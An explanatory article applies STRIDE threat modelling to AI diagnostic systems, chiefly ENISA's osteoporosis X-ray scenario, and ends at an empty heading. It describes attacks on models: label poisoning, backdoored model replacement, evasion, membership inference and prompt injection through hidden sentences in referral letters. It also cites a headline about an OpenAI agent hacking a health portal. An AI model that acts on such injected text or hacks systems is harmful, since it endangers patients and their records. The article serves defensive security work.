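# STRIDE threat modelling for AI-enabled medical diagnostic systems

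## What is STRIDE, and what does an AI diagnostic system consist of?

STRIDE is a method for finding security threats to a computer system, ideally before the design is final. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system as a set of connected parts and asks which of the six could happen to each part. The analyst records the answers in a threat model, a structured account of the system's parts, what could go wrong in an attack, and what the system's makers do about it.

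An AI diagnostic system is software in which a trained model helps a clinician decide whether a patient has a disease, for instance by scoring an X-ray. It faces the same threats as other hospital software, such as stolen passwords and ransomware, and also threats that exploit how a model learns or computes. STRIDE's inventors were thinking about Windows and Office, and did not have this second kind of threat in mind.

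### The six categories

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced STRIDE to the authors' colleagues at Microsoft through an internal journal, and the paper was not public for more than a decade. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack calls it revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats. Shostack, who later ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, had co-written another paper at about the same time. He describes its stance as roughly that experts had thought hard and would now share their results.

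Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, a stranger reading X-rays as they cross a network is a threat, and the missing encryption that allows it is the vulnerability.

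*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) pairs each STRIDE category with the security property it violates. The healthcare examples below come from the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), a training resource that the MITRE Corporation and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) wrote with funding from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Category | Property violated | What happens | Example |
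|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone or something passes for a user or component that it is not | Logging on with another nurse's credentials |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or the system without authority | Changing patient data to incorrect values |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone takes an action and can plausibly deny it, or disputes that it took place | Denying that a patient received a prescribed treatment |
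| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Data reach people who should not see them | Health data travel over an unencrypted Bluetooth connection |
| Denial of service | Availability | Legitimate users lose access to a function | A flood of bad pairing requests blocks a blood-oxygen sensor |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains rights that the security policy does not grant | A patient exploits a flaw in a web portal to see every patient's data |

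Beginners have the most trouble with repudiation. MITRE and MDIC suggest looking for places where subverting a process would have financial or legal consequences, and note that the deceiver may be a legitimate user. For example, a clinician using their own account could see a warning and later deny having seen it.

The categories also overlap. The patient in the last row has gained rights and read confidential data, so the threat fits two categories. MITRE and MDIC tell teams to pick a good enough category and move on, which is sensible because the list is meant to help people notice threats. Kohnfelder and Garg left some dangers outside the six categories, including the rogue administrator, whom they thought software could do very little to stop.

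### Four questions

Finding threats is one stage of a longer job. MITRE and MDIC organise the whole job around four questions that Shostack devised:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The team answers the first question with a diagram or some other description of the system, and can use STRIDE to answer the second. For the third, it decides whether to eliminate, mitigate or accept each threat, or transfer it to someone else. The fourth is a review, and its wording varies slightly. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a practitioners' statement that MITRE and MDIC quote in their introduction, asks whether we did "a good enough job". That is probably the fairer test, since Hernan and colleagues concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

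Teams go back and forth between the questions, because a threat that has no place on the diagram usually means the diagram is incomplete. For the second question, MITRE and MDIC advise teams to imagine that the existing security controls are absent. Otherwise, a team might dismiss eavesdropping because the connection is encrypted, and never ask what happens if the encryption fails.

### The osteoporosis system

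A case detailed enough to work through comes from ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA made up the scenario but kept it close to practice. A radiology practice wants to read X-rays faster and to get better at diagnosing osteoporosis, a disease that thins the bones and makes fractures more likely. Each examination runs as follows:

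1. The scanner takes the X-ray and sends it by cable to an on-site computer, the diagnostic workstation.
2. The radiologist enters the patient's name, age, sex and body mass index (BMI).
3. The workstation sends the image, age, sex and BMI to a machine learning model on a rented cloud server.
4. The model returns the probability that the bone shows osteoporosis.
5. The radiologist looks at the image and the probability and makes the diagnosis.

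The radiologist can also work without the model, and for that reason ENISA would tolerate an outage of a few days.

The model is a convolutional neural network, a standard design for classifying images. The practice could not afford to train one from scratch, so it downloads a network that a large technology company has already trained on a huge public collection of images. The practice's data scientists then retrain the last layers on its own X-rays. The network takes in the patient's age, sex and BMI just before the final layer. It outputs two probabilities, one for "osteoporosis" and one for "normal", which add up to 1. The radiologists would rather see a false alarm than miss a case, so the data scientists prioritise catching as many true cases as possible.

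The practice keeps three separate databases in the cloud:

- **Historical training images.** These are X-rays of former patients, with age, sex and BMI. Radiologists label each one as showing osteoporosis or not, and the model learns from their labels.
- **Retraining data.** For every new patient the practice stores a pseudonymised record: the image, age, sex, BMI, the model's probability and the radiologist's diagnosis. The data scientists and the radiologist in charge of the project can open this database, and they retrain the model on it when performance falls below an agreed level.
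- **Patient files.** These hold the name, image, probability, age and BMI for a fixed period, so that someone can audit the diagnosis if it ends in court.

ENISA calls the historical images "anonymised" in some places and "pseudonymised" in others. The threat model has to specify which they are, because anyone with the right additional information can trace a pseudonymised record back to a person, which should be impossible with a properly anonymised one. The retraining database also matters for security, because a false image or wrong diagnosis entered at the workstation can later be used to train the model.

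In ENISA's account, the X-ray goes straight from scanner to workstation. In a hospital, it would normally be sent using DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. It would also pass through a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores images and sends them to viewers and other software. PACS is nearly ubiquitous in healthcare, according to *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST.

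### Drawing the system

STRIDE analysts usually work from a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element. An external entity is anything outside the team's control, people included. A process is running code, a data store is any place where data rest, and a data flow is data in motion between the other elements. ENISA sorted its threats under headings of its own, such as evasion, poisoning and data disclosure, so using STRIDE on its system means first translating the description into these elements. A rough version looks like this:

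| Element | In the osteoporosis system |
|---|---|
| External entities | Patients; radiologists; data scientists; the cloud provider; the company that publishes the pre-trained network |
| Processes | Scanner software; workstation software; the model server that answers requests; the retraining job |
| Data stores | Historical images with their labels; retraining database; patient-file database; the stored model |
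| Data flows | X-ray to workstation; image, age, sex and BMI to the model server; probability back; new records to the retraining database; new records to the patient-file database; pre-trained network to the retraining job; historical images to the retraining job; newer images to the retraining job; finished model to its store |

Hernan and colleagues give rules of thumb for checking such a diagram, and two of them expose gaps in this one. First, every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. The patient-file database exists for auditors, but ENISA's list of actors does not include any. Second, data cannot move from a person to a data store without a process in between. The radiologists' labels must therefore reach the database through a labelling program, but ENISA's list of assets does not include one. An analyst who leaves that program off the diagram will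 not ask who could tamper with it, even though every label the model learns from passes through it.

The last element is the trust boundary, which Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* defines as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. MITRE and MDIC stress that a boundary records the team's assumptions about who can do what, and they recommend drawing it as a closed dashed shape so everyone can see what is inside. A boundary probably belongs wherever there is a firewall, a lock or a login, or where data or code passes to or from an outsider's machine.

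By those tests, the osteoporosis system needs at least three boundaries: one around the scanner and workstation in the practice, one around the practice's cloud servers, and one around the source of the pre-trained network. Every request for a diagnosis crosses the first two, while the retraining images stay inside the cloud boundary on their way to the retraining job. Hernan and colleagues describe an old disagreement about whether to analyse such internal flows. A strict theorist would skip them because the team trusts everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would object that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues resolve this by giving most of the effort to exposed flows but still checking internal ones, because the assumption behind the boundary (for example, that only the right people can reach the cloud storage) may be false.

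### Which threats apply to which part

Not every category makes sense for every element. The standard table, in MITRE and MDIC's version but with rows and columns swapped, is this:

| Category | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | yes | yes | | |
| Tampering | | yes | yes | yes |
| Repudiation | yes | yes | ? | |
| Information disclosure | | yes | yes | yes |
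| Denial of service | | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevation of privilege | | yes | | |

All six threat categories apply to a process, but only three apply to a data flow, because data in transit can only be altered, read or stopped. External entities get two categories because the team knows too little about how they work internally to analyse more. The question mark shows where practice differs. Hernan and colleagues left that cell empty, but some data stores are logs, and an attacker who deletes a log destroys the evidence of who did what. Some organisations record that threat against the store, others against the process that manages it.

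Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard derived the approach behind the table from an unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases that had reached Microsoft's security response team. Shostack does not claim that it holds universally. It concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected that other organisations might extend or replace it, as later adaptations for machine learning do. A blank cell therefore means only that Microsoft did not tend to see that threat there, and the threat could still occur.

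STRIDE per element means applying this table to each element of the diagram. The osteoporosis system as drawn above gives 73 combinations to examine, excluding the question marks. That is manageable, but Shostack says typical diagrams have 10 to 150 elements, and the larger ones take considerable time.

The alternative is STRIDE per interaction, in which the analyst looks at a source, a data flow and a destination together. For example, an analyst working per element asks once whether someone could spoof the model server, while an analyst working per interaction considers each exchange between the workstation and the server separately. When the workstation sends an image, an impostor server could collect patient data, which would breach the patient's privacy. When the probability comes back, an impostor could give the radiologist a false score, which could lead to a missed diagnosis.

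In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues argue for analysing interactions between elements rather than each element in isolation. They worked on LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart of STRIDE, and argue that analysing elements in isolation misses threats when an element takes part in several exchanges, raises threats that cannot apply, and records the same threat two or three times. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and worked examples.

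The experimental evidence, however, leans towards the per-element variant. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018), 110 master's students in 27 teams analysed a home-monitoring system, with each team using one variant. Per-element teams found on average 62 per cent of the threats present, against 49 per cent for per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, about 60 per cent of the reported threats were correct. The per-element teams also found more correct threats per hour (4.35 against 3.27), but that difference could be due to chance.

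The participants were students with little security training, and the per-interaction method uses a larger reference table, which *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes as more suitable for experts. The result is therefore most relevant to teams without a security specialist, as is likely in a radiology practice. Such a team would do better to start with the per-element method. If time is short, it can begin, as MITRE and MDIC suggest, with whatever crosses a trust boundary. In the osteoporosis system, that means the request to the cloud, the probability it returns, the new records sent to the retraining and patient-file databases, and the downloaded network.

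## How do the six categories map onto a diagnostic pipeline?

The standard STRIDE table assigns threats by type of element, but a trained model has no obvious type. The team will examine it for two kinds of threat if the analyst draws it as an external entity, four if it is drawn as a data store, and all six if it is drawn as a process. The analyst's choice therefore partly decides which threats the team finds.

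### How to draw the model

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) worked through this choice for a healthcare system that develops its own model. Sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app passes the readings to a central healthcare system. The central system gets predictions from the model for doctors and patients to use. The system is hypothetical, so the study tested no attacks on it. The system's diagram has 2 external entities (patients and doctors), 10 processes, 2 data stores, 25 data flows and 6 trust boundaries.

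Four of the processes belong to machine learning. Data engineering cleans and labels the raw data, model training builds a first model, model tuning optimises its settings, and performance monitoring regularly checks the accuracy of the finished model. A model registry stores each model with its version and metadata.

Jaal and Bahsi draw the registry as a data store rather than an external entity, which is how Cagnazzo and colleagues drew the whole model in a 2018 study of mobile health systems. In STRIDE, analysts check an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation, so an analyst who copies the 2018 drawing never checks whether someone could alter or steal the model. Analysts check a data store for both threats. Jaal and Bahsi also decided against drawing the registry as a process, because a registry behaves like a database. It answers requests from other components but does not start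 connections or deal with end users.

Their diagram shows the registry as a data store, but the registry also receives patient data and returns predictions, so it runs the model as well as storing it. That makes it a process too, and an analyst who sees only a data store will not ask whether an impostor could answer in the model's place, or whether a crafted request could give its sender extra rights. The diagram of the osteoporosis system avoids this problem by showing a model server (a process) and a stored model (a data store) separately. The analyst then asks all six questions about the running model and still asks who could replace the file it loads.

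### Where to put the boundaries

Jaal and Bahsi skip any element that exchanges data only with others inside its own boundary, so the placement of boundaries affects which threats they analyse. They draw one boundary around data engineering, one around training and tuning, and one around the registry and performance monitoring. Labelled data cross from data engineering into training, so the analysis covers poisoning, the corruption of training data. Jaal and Bahsi separate these two stages because different teams may run them and because attackers are particularly interested in labels. The trained model moves from training to tuning within a single boundary, so they leave that transfer out, assuming that the organisation's procedures protect it.

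This rule would work badly for the osteoporosis system, where a single boundary surrounds all the cloud servers. The stored model receives data from the retraining job and sends data to the model server, both inside that boundary, so the analysis would omit the model and the threat of someone replacing it. The practice could follow Hernan and colleagues and check internal flows anyway. It could also divide the cloud into three zones: the databases and labelling program, the retraining job, and the model server with its registry. The labelled images and the finished model would then both cross a boundary.

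Microsoft's guidance gives another reason not to trust the inside of the cloud. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its provider. They put training data stores and their host machines within the scope of the threat model. Their review questions include who can contribute to the training data, how the team would notice poisoning, and whether it could go back to an earlier model. At the radiology practice, anyone who can use the workstation can contribute to the training data, because new examinations feed the retraining database.

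### What Jaal and Bahsi found

An analyst using STRIDE asks whether someone could tamper with a request to the model, but STRIDE does not list the ways of doing so. Jaal and Bahsi drew these from Microsoft's guidance and the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and their training data. NIST published a newer edition in 2025. Without such a catalogue, an analyst could ask all the right questions about the model server and still overlook membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given patient's record was in its training data.

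The analysis produced 18 threats to the machine learning parts, 8 of them ML-specific and 10 conventional. Jaal (2024), in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, the master's thesis behind the paper, lists them all:

| Where | ML-specific threats | Conventional threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Poisoning; evasion; model extraction; membership inference; reconstruction of training data | Disclosure of patient data; untrustworthy data; model replacement; model theft; denial of service |
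| Data store | Model reprogramming | Model replacement; model theft |
| Processes | Poisoning; model reprogramming | Disclosure of patient data; untrustworthy data; model theft |

The list contains 11 different threats, several of which appear in more than one row. Reprogramming here means altering an existing model so that its outputs are wrong or biased. The columns separate threats by the attacker's method. For example, breaking into the registry and copying the model file is conventional theft, while building a near copy from the model's answers to many queries is model extraction, which is ML-specific.

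None of the 18 threats is classed as repudiation or elevation of privilege. Jaal discusses both, noting that an attacker who can hide a change to the model may delay its discovery. The thesis treats them as general threats that could enable attacks on the model, but the list includes other general threats, such as denial of service. A threat model for a diagnostic system needs to include repudiation if the system's records may be used in court.

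The thesis also claims that ML-specific attacks need a conventional attack first. The later paper says only that this is true in various situations, which is more accurate. Marshall and colleagues note that many attacks on models begin with legitimate access to the query interface. A hospital that has secured its network therefore still has to consider what its authorised users could do with the model.

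Jaal and Bahsi had no complete list of real threats to compare theirs with, so they surveyed four experts from their own professional networks. The experts received the diagrams and the list and answered 27 questions. All four thought the diagram made sense in general, a data store was a valid choice for the registry, and every listed threat was relevant. One would have split the registry into one part for the deployed model and another for older models and metadata. Three wanted performance monitoring to begin earlier, during tuning.

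Four acquaintances' agreement with a finished list is weak evidence that the list is complete, although Jaal concludes from it that the thesis had found all the relevant ML-specific threats. The experts' additions are more informative. They mentioned privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees, physical attacks and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these were not specific to machine learning, but conceded that some deserved another look. The reply does not hold for backdoors. Besides secret ways into ordinary software, the term covers hidden behaviours in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Jaal's own thesis lists backdoor poisoning as a danger to the training data.

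### Starting from assets instead

An analyst can also begin with the things worth protecting and ask how each could fail. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, do this in a method called STRIDE-AI, which they first presented at a conference in 2021. They combine STRIDE with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. The team takes each asset through four steps:

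1. List what the asset is supposed to do.
2. List what it needs from other assets in order to do it.
3. Identify defects that could stop it from doing so, with their causes or effects.
4. Match each failure to the security property it violates, and so to a STRIDE category.

The learning algorithm uses the labels on the historical X-rays to learn which images show osteoporosis, so a radiologist has to judge each image. The labels fail if enough of them are wrong. If an outsider caused the errors, the failure violates integrity and falls under tampering.

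For the last step, Mauri and Damiani redefine the six security properties so that they apply to models:

| Property (and threat) | STRIDE-AI's definition | Example of a breach in the osteoporosis system |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (spoofing) | One can verify that the model generated the output | The workstation accepts a probability from an impostor server |
| Integrity (tampering) | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its life cycle | An intruder changes labels in the training data |
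| Non-repudiation (repudiation) | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output | After a missed diagnosis, nobody can prove what score the model gave |
| Confidentiality (information disclosure) | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Scores reveal that a certain patient's X-ray was in the training data |
| Availability (denial of service) | The model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise | The server runs normally, but its probabilities are no better than guesses |
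| Authorisation (elevation of privilege) | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs | A stranger submits images and collects scores |

STRIDE-AI changes the meaning of availability most. It counts a model that responds promptly with nonsense as unavailable, whereas a hospital's IT department would normally call a server available if it responds. An attacker who ruins the model's accuracy has therefore caused a denial of service. The definition of integrity has a gap because it covers only unauthorised third parties. A radiologist authorised to enter labels could enter false ones without violating it.

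Mauri and Damiani also define confidentiality formally for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on a labelled set *f*, and let *F′* be the model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random record *r* replaces one record *e*. The training set is confidential if, for every record *e*, an observer can infer the same about *e* from *F* as from *F′*. A patient's X-ray should therefore be no more exposed than if the practice had left it out of the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, fails this test badly because the model contains the training set.

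STRIDE-AI then assigns properties and threats to each kind of asset. Three of its assets matter most here:

| Asset | How it can fail | Properties at stake | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
| Trained model | Real inputs differ so much from the training data that performance drops | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
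| Deployed model | It performs below the required level, or someone doctors it to benefit a third party | All six | All six |

A medical team should not copy this mapping unchanged. It leaves out information disclosure for labelled data, although Mauri and Damiani's own formal definition of confidentiality concerns such data. Their case study is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants, where the training data are mostly voltages, currents and alarms. At the radiology practice, the labelled data are patients' X-rays and diagnoses. The ordinary STRIDE table is safer here because it lists disclosure as a threat to every data store.

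Jaal and Bahsi object to STRIDE-AI on other grounds. They say its diagram uses non-standard notation, the link between the diagram and the threats is unclear, and FMEA is complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering. Jaal's thesis adds that the diagram omits crucial processes, such as data engineering and model training. The complaints about the diagram are reasonable, since a team needs to know where in the system a threat enters. The complaint about complexity is less convincing, because many of the questions Mauri and Damiani give teams are plain, such as what could go wrong with this asset and what has gone wrong with it in the past.

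Starting from assets also reveals details that a coarse diagram hides. STRIDE-AI has separate entries for pre-processed data and for the test cases that check a model in use. Image software often rescales an X-ray before the network sees it, and Mauri and Damiani report attacks in which an image looks different at a particular size. They also report tampering with test cases to make a model's accuracy misleading. This matters to the radiology practice because it retrains its model only when measured performance falls too low.

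*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) continues in this direction with ThreatFinderAI, a tool that guides analysts through assets, threats and countermeasures and quantifies the remaining risk. Microsoft now also advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and counts user safety as an asset. For the radiology practice, the equivalent asset would be a correct diagnosis, which does not appear on a data flow diagram.

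### If the system contains a language model

Unlike the osteoporosis network, a large language model (LLM) accepts and produces free text, which gives an attacker more opportunities. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to a health assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The assistant's software fetches patient records and outside medical knowledge, and an LLM turns them into an answer. The paper's diagram of the system has 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores, 33 data flows and 8 boundaries.

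Nagaraja and Bahsi sort threats into conventional, adversarial (ML-specific) and conversational. Conversational threats are attacks through the text that the LLM reads, especially prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that an attacker has put in that text. The attacker can type the instructions directly or hide them in a source that the system will later consult. Much of an earlier chatbot study, *Taxonomy of AISecOps Threat Modeling for Cloud Based Medical Chatbots* (Annette, Banu and colleagues, 2023), covers familiar network and database attacks. It also covers disguised voice commands that fool speech recognition.

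Nagaraja and Bahsi again had to decide how to draw the model, and they drew their LLM as a process. They argue that treating it as a data store would leave out spoofing and elevation of privilege, although an attacker could impersonate the component that sends prompts, and an LLM with badly configured access could reach data it should not. They add that they would have drawn the LLM as an external entity if the hospital had used it through an outside provider's interface, and the main threats would then have been spoofing and repudiation. However, an LLM is no harder to manipulate when someone else hosts it, so a hospital that uses a provider's LLM should check for the remaining threat categories in the data flows to and from it and in any software that acts on its answers.

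Prompt injection appears twice in the analysis as tampering, once in the flow from the user to the web application and once in the LLM itself. Listing it twice is useful because the defences differ. The hospital can filter incoming text, and it can train the model to reject improper instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that filtering belongs to security staff and training to data scientists, two groups that often work independently.

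Two of their exclusions are harder to accept. They leave poisoned training data to the contract with the model's supplier, but even with a contract, a poisoned model could still be running on the hospital's server. They also assume that the LLM's answers are trustworthy, and so exclude the risk of people relying on them too much. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* includes overreliance among the risks that a threat model should cover, and correct responses among the assets.

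Microsoft also observes that data and control paths blur in such systems, because the model can treat ordinary language as a command. Suppose the radiology practice added an LLM to summarise referral letters. The present system leaves the letters for the radiologist to read, but an LLM could follow a hidden sentence telling it to leave out a previous fracture, which would be tampering. If the LLM could also open the patient-file database, the same sentence might make it reveal another patient's records, which would be information disclosure and elevation of privilege. The analyst would have to draw the letter as a data flow from an outsider into a process.

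### The osteoporosis system, element by element

The table below gives one example threat for each category that applies to each of seven elements of the osteoporosis system. A full threat model would have several threats in most cells. The elements have the same types as in the earlier diagram, but the stored model is now called the registry and an account represents the radiologist. Whether repudiation applies to data stores is disputed, but the table includes it for both of them because they hold or need records of who changed what.

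| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Another device poses as the scanner and sends X-rays | Malware alters X-rays before they leave the scanner | An operator denies having taken an X-ray | Someone copies X-rays that remain on the scanner | Ransomware stops the scanner | An operator gains administrator rights |
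| Image flow to the model server | | Someone alters the image so that the model misses osteoporosis | | Someone reads the image, age, sex and BMI in transit | Someone blocks the connection to the cloud | |
| Model server | An impostor server collects images and returns invented scores | An intruder alters the software to lower every score | Nobody can prove which model version gave a score | Repeated queries reveal that a patient was in the training data | A flood of requests delays real ones | A user who may only request scores gains the right to replace the model |
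| Model registry | | An intruder replaces the model with one that has a backdoor | Someone replaces a model and deletes the log entry | Someone copies the model file | Someone deletes every stored version | |
| Labelled data | | Someone changes "osteoporosis" labels to "normal" | A radiologist denies having entered a label | Someone copies the X-rays and diagnoses | Ransomware locks the images and prevents retraining | |
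| Result flow to the workstation | | Someone changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 | | Someone reads a patient's score | Someone blocks the score, and the radiologist works without it | |
| Radiologist's account | A thief uses the radiologist's password to enter false diagnoses | | The radiologist denies having seen a high score | | | |

Three of the 28 threats are clearly ML-specific: the altered image that causes the model to give a wrong result, the queries that reveal a patient's presence in the training data, and the changed labels. The replaced model is borderline. Jaal and Bahsi would call it conventional because the attacker only swaps a file, but making a backdoored model requires knowledge of machine learning. The rest could happen to almost any networked hospital software, although some, such as the thief's false diagnoses, would also end up in the training data.

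The blank cells in the labelled-data row leave out whether the X-rays really came from the practice's own patients. STRIDE-AI covers this because it requires labelled data to be authentic. The ordinary method covers it under the labelling program and whatever process imports the images, which is one more reason to put the labelling program on the diagram.

### Threats that fit two categories

A forged X-ray can be spoofing or tampering, depending on how it got in. If an intruder uses a laptop to impersonate the scanner and send an invented image, the threat is spoofing, and the workstation needs to verify which device sent the image. If the intruder changes a genuine image on its way to the server, the threat is tampering, and verifying the scanner's identity will not help. Malware inside the real scanner is also tampering, but checking the device's identity and protecting the data in transit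 would not expose it, because the image is already false when it leaves the scanner. The team should list all three, since they are different threats with the same result. MITRE and MDIC's advice to pick a good enough category and move on is sound for a single threat.

Poisoned labels are harder to categorise, because the category also depends on what the attacker wants. Mauri and Damiani put attacks on labelled data under spoofing and tampering. NIST's taxonomy, as Jaal reports it, divides poisoning into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks. Availability poisoning makes the whole model useless, so by STRIDE-AI's definition it is also a denial of service. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on chosen cases while it appears to work normally on others, which fits tampering better. The false label may look identical in both cases, so it makes sense to name the threat after the attacker's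 way in (a stolen account, an altered file, a dishonest radiologist) and to record the possible effects next to it.

Experts disagree about how to classify evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. Jaal and Bahsi class it as tampering with the request to the model. Marshall and colleagues compare it to remote elevation of privilege when the attacker obtains a chosen result, on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model. They compare it to a temporary denial of service when the attacker wants any wrong answer. They do not regard membership inference as a security issue and would have a privacy team respond to it. Counts of threats per category are therefore hard to compare between studies, and a practice that hands each category to a different specialist should first agree who is responsible for evasion.

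## Who would attack a diagnostic system, and what access do they have?

The radiology practice cannot defend against all 28 threats in that table at once. To choose between them it needs to know who might carry them out, which the STRIDE questions do not cover. A threat actor is a person, group or automated agent that could carry out a threat. For each one, the analyst records a motive, a level of skill and the access the actor starts with. Access is the safest of these to plan around, because the practice can check and restrict it but can only guess at motives. In the osteoporosis system, an actor's access can be:

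- **None.** The actor reaches only what anyone on the internet can reach, such as a login page.
- **Network.** The actor controls a machine inside the practice or its cloud, or can intercept the traffic between them.
- **User account.** The actor can log in and use the system as a radiologist or other member of staff would.
- **Training data.** The actor can read, add or change X-rays and labels.
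- **Model files.** The actor can copy or replace the stored model.

Attackers can move from one level of access to another. ENISA describes an outsider who gets into the databases or the model server by guessing a password or reusing one stolen elsewhere.

### Criminals after money

Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them (denial of service in STRIDE), and many also copy the files and threaten to publish them (information disclosure). They start with no access and need ordinary network intrusion skills, but no knowledge of machine learning. In 2024, one such group attacked Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for London hospitals. *Healthcare Malware Hunt, Part 1* (Amri, Molige and dos Santos, 2025) reports that healthcare was the most targeted critical infrastructure sector in both 2023 and 2024, and that many of the attacks involved ransomware. In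 *Labor's Complacency Leaves Aussies Exposed Online*, three Australian opposition politicians, Ley, Taylor and Duniam, say that ransomware attacks on healthcare have doubled, citing a report by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency. They were attacking the government's record, so that figure needs checking against the ASD report.

ENISA's tolerance for an outage of a few days makes sense if the cloud model alone fails. Ransomware that reached the workstation would probably lock the images too, so the radiologist could not read them.

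Data thieves want patient records. ENISA expects them to use stolen X-rays and names for phishing or targeted advertising, and warns that insurers, lenders or employers might turn a patient down if they learned of the patient's illness. The patient-file database is the obvious target because it holds names. In ENISA's scenarios, thieves could take over an account or exploit a flaw in the database, trick someone into installing spyware on the workstation, or copy unencrypted databases from a poorly protected data centre.

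Thefts of health data are well documented. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists two of the largest in Australia. The insurer Medibank lost data on about 9.7 million current and former customers in 2022. MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, disclosed an attack in 2024 that exposed the data of about 12.9 million people, and later went into administration.

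A more recent case comes from New Zealand, where hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents in the patient portal Manage My Health in December 2025. According to Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach*, the country's Privacy Commissioner found that both the company and the public health service had too few security controls. Many patients had not known that they had an account, or that the company kept it after they changed doctors. The breaches at these three organisations are a fair guide to the risk for the patient-file database, which would interest the same thieves, although none of the data was lost through a diagnostic model. They are also a good reason to delete files on time.

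### People who already have access

A radiologist, data scientist or network administrator can do a great deal of harm with little technical skill by using the system as it was built. Their motives might be a grudge, money, curiosity about a neighbour's health or a wish to hide a mistake. The likely STRIDE categories are tampering, information disclosure and repudiation, along with elevation of privilege if they exceed their access rights and spoofing if they use a colleague's password.

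Some insiders unintentionally give attackers an opening. ENISA's examples are an administrator who accidentally makes a database public, and a radiologist who avoids the official tool and keeps patient data in unmonitored text files. ENISA also considers the medical practice itself, which might be tempted to resell patient data to insurers. STRIDE is poorly suited to that case because the practice decides who is authorised to do what. ENISA treats it as a privacy threat, and a privacy method such as LINDDUN is better suited to finding it.

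ENISA's most interesting insider is the malicious labeller, a radiologist who deliberately mislabels X-rays while the practice is building its training set. The radiologist wants the model either to make particular predictions or to perform badly in general. ENISA suggests three possible motives:

- The radiologist wants to discriminate against an ethnic, racial or sexual group.
- The radiologist is afraid of being replaced by AI.
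- A competing practice has offered money.

The attacker's motive affects how visible the damage would be. A radiologist who fears replacement wants the model to fail openly, and the practice's performance monitoring could detect that. A radiologist who wants worse diagnoses for women would prefer a model that looks accurate overall, so the practice would notice the harm only if it compared results for men and women.

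A malicious radiologist's false labels might escape the initial tests. In ENISA's scenario, the practice randomly sets aside 10 per cent of its labelled X-rays for testing, so some of the false labels would end up in the test set, and a model that had learned them could still score well. Someone other than that radiologist has to label the test images, or at least check them.

A radiologist who labels training images could enter false labels with only an account in the labelling program and enough knowledge of radiology to choose errors that look honest. STRIDE classes this as tampering, and also as repudiation if the radiologist later denies entering the labels or calls them mistakes. This hypothetical example shows that the access exists, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone abuses it. A practice that paid an outside firm to label its images would give the same access to people it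 had never met. How much false labels change a model is a question for the discussion of poisoning.

Suppliers have the widest access. An administrator at the cloud provider may be able to reach all three databases and the model server, which would make attacks in all six STRIDE categories possible. The company that publishes the pre-trained network could alter it before the practice downloads it, without needing access to the practice's systems. Neither company has much to gain from harming a small radiology practice, so the more plausible attacker is a dishonest employee or an intruder who has broken into the supplier to reach its customers.

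ENISA is mainly worried that a cloud provider's negligent security will let an intruder into the data centre. Manage My Health fits that pattern because it is a private company that held some information from Northland's public hospitals. Encrypting the databases with keys that only the practice holds would limit what a cloud administrator could read. It would protect the model server less, because the server normally has to decrypt each X-ray to score it.

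### People with a stake in the result

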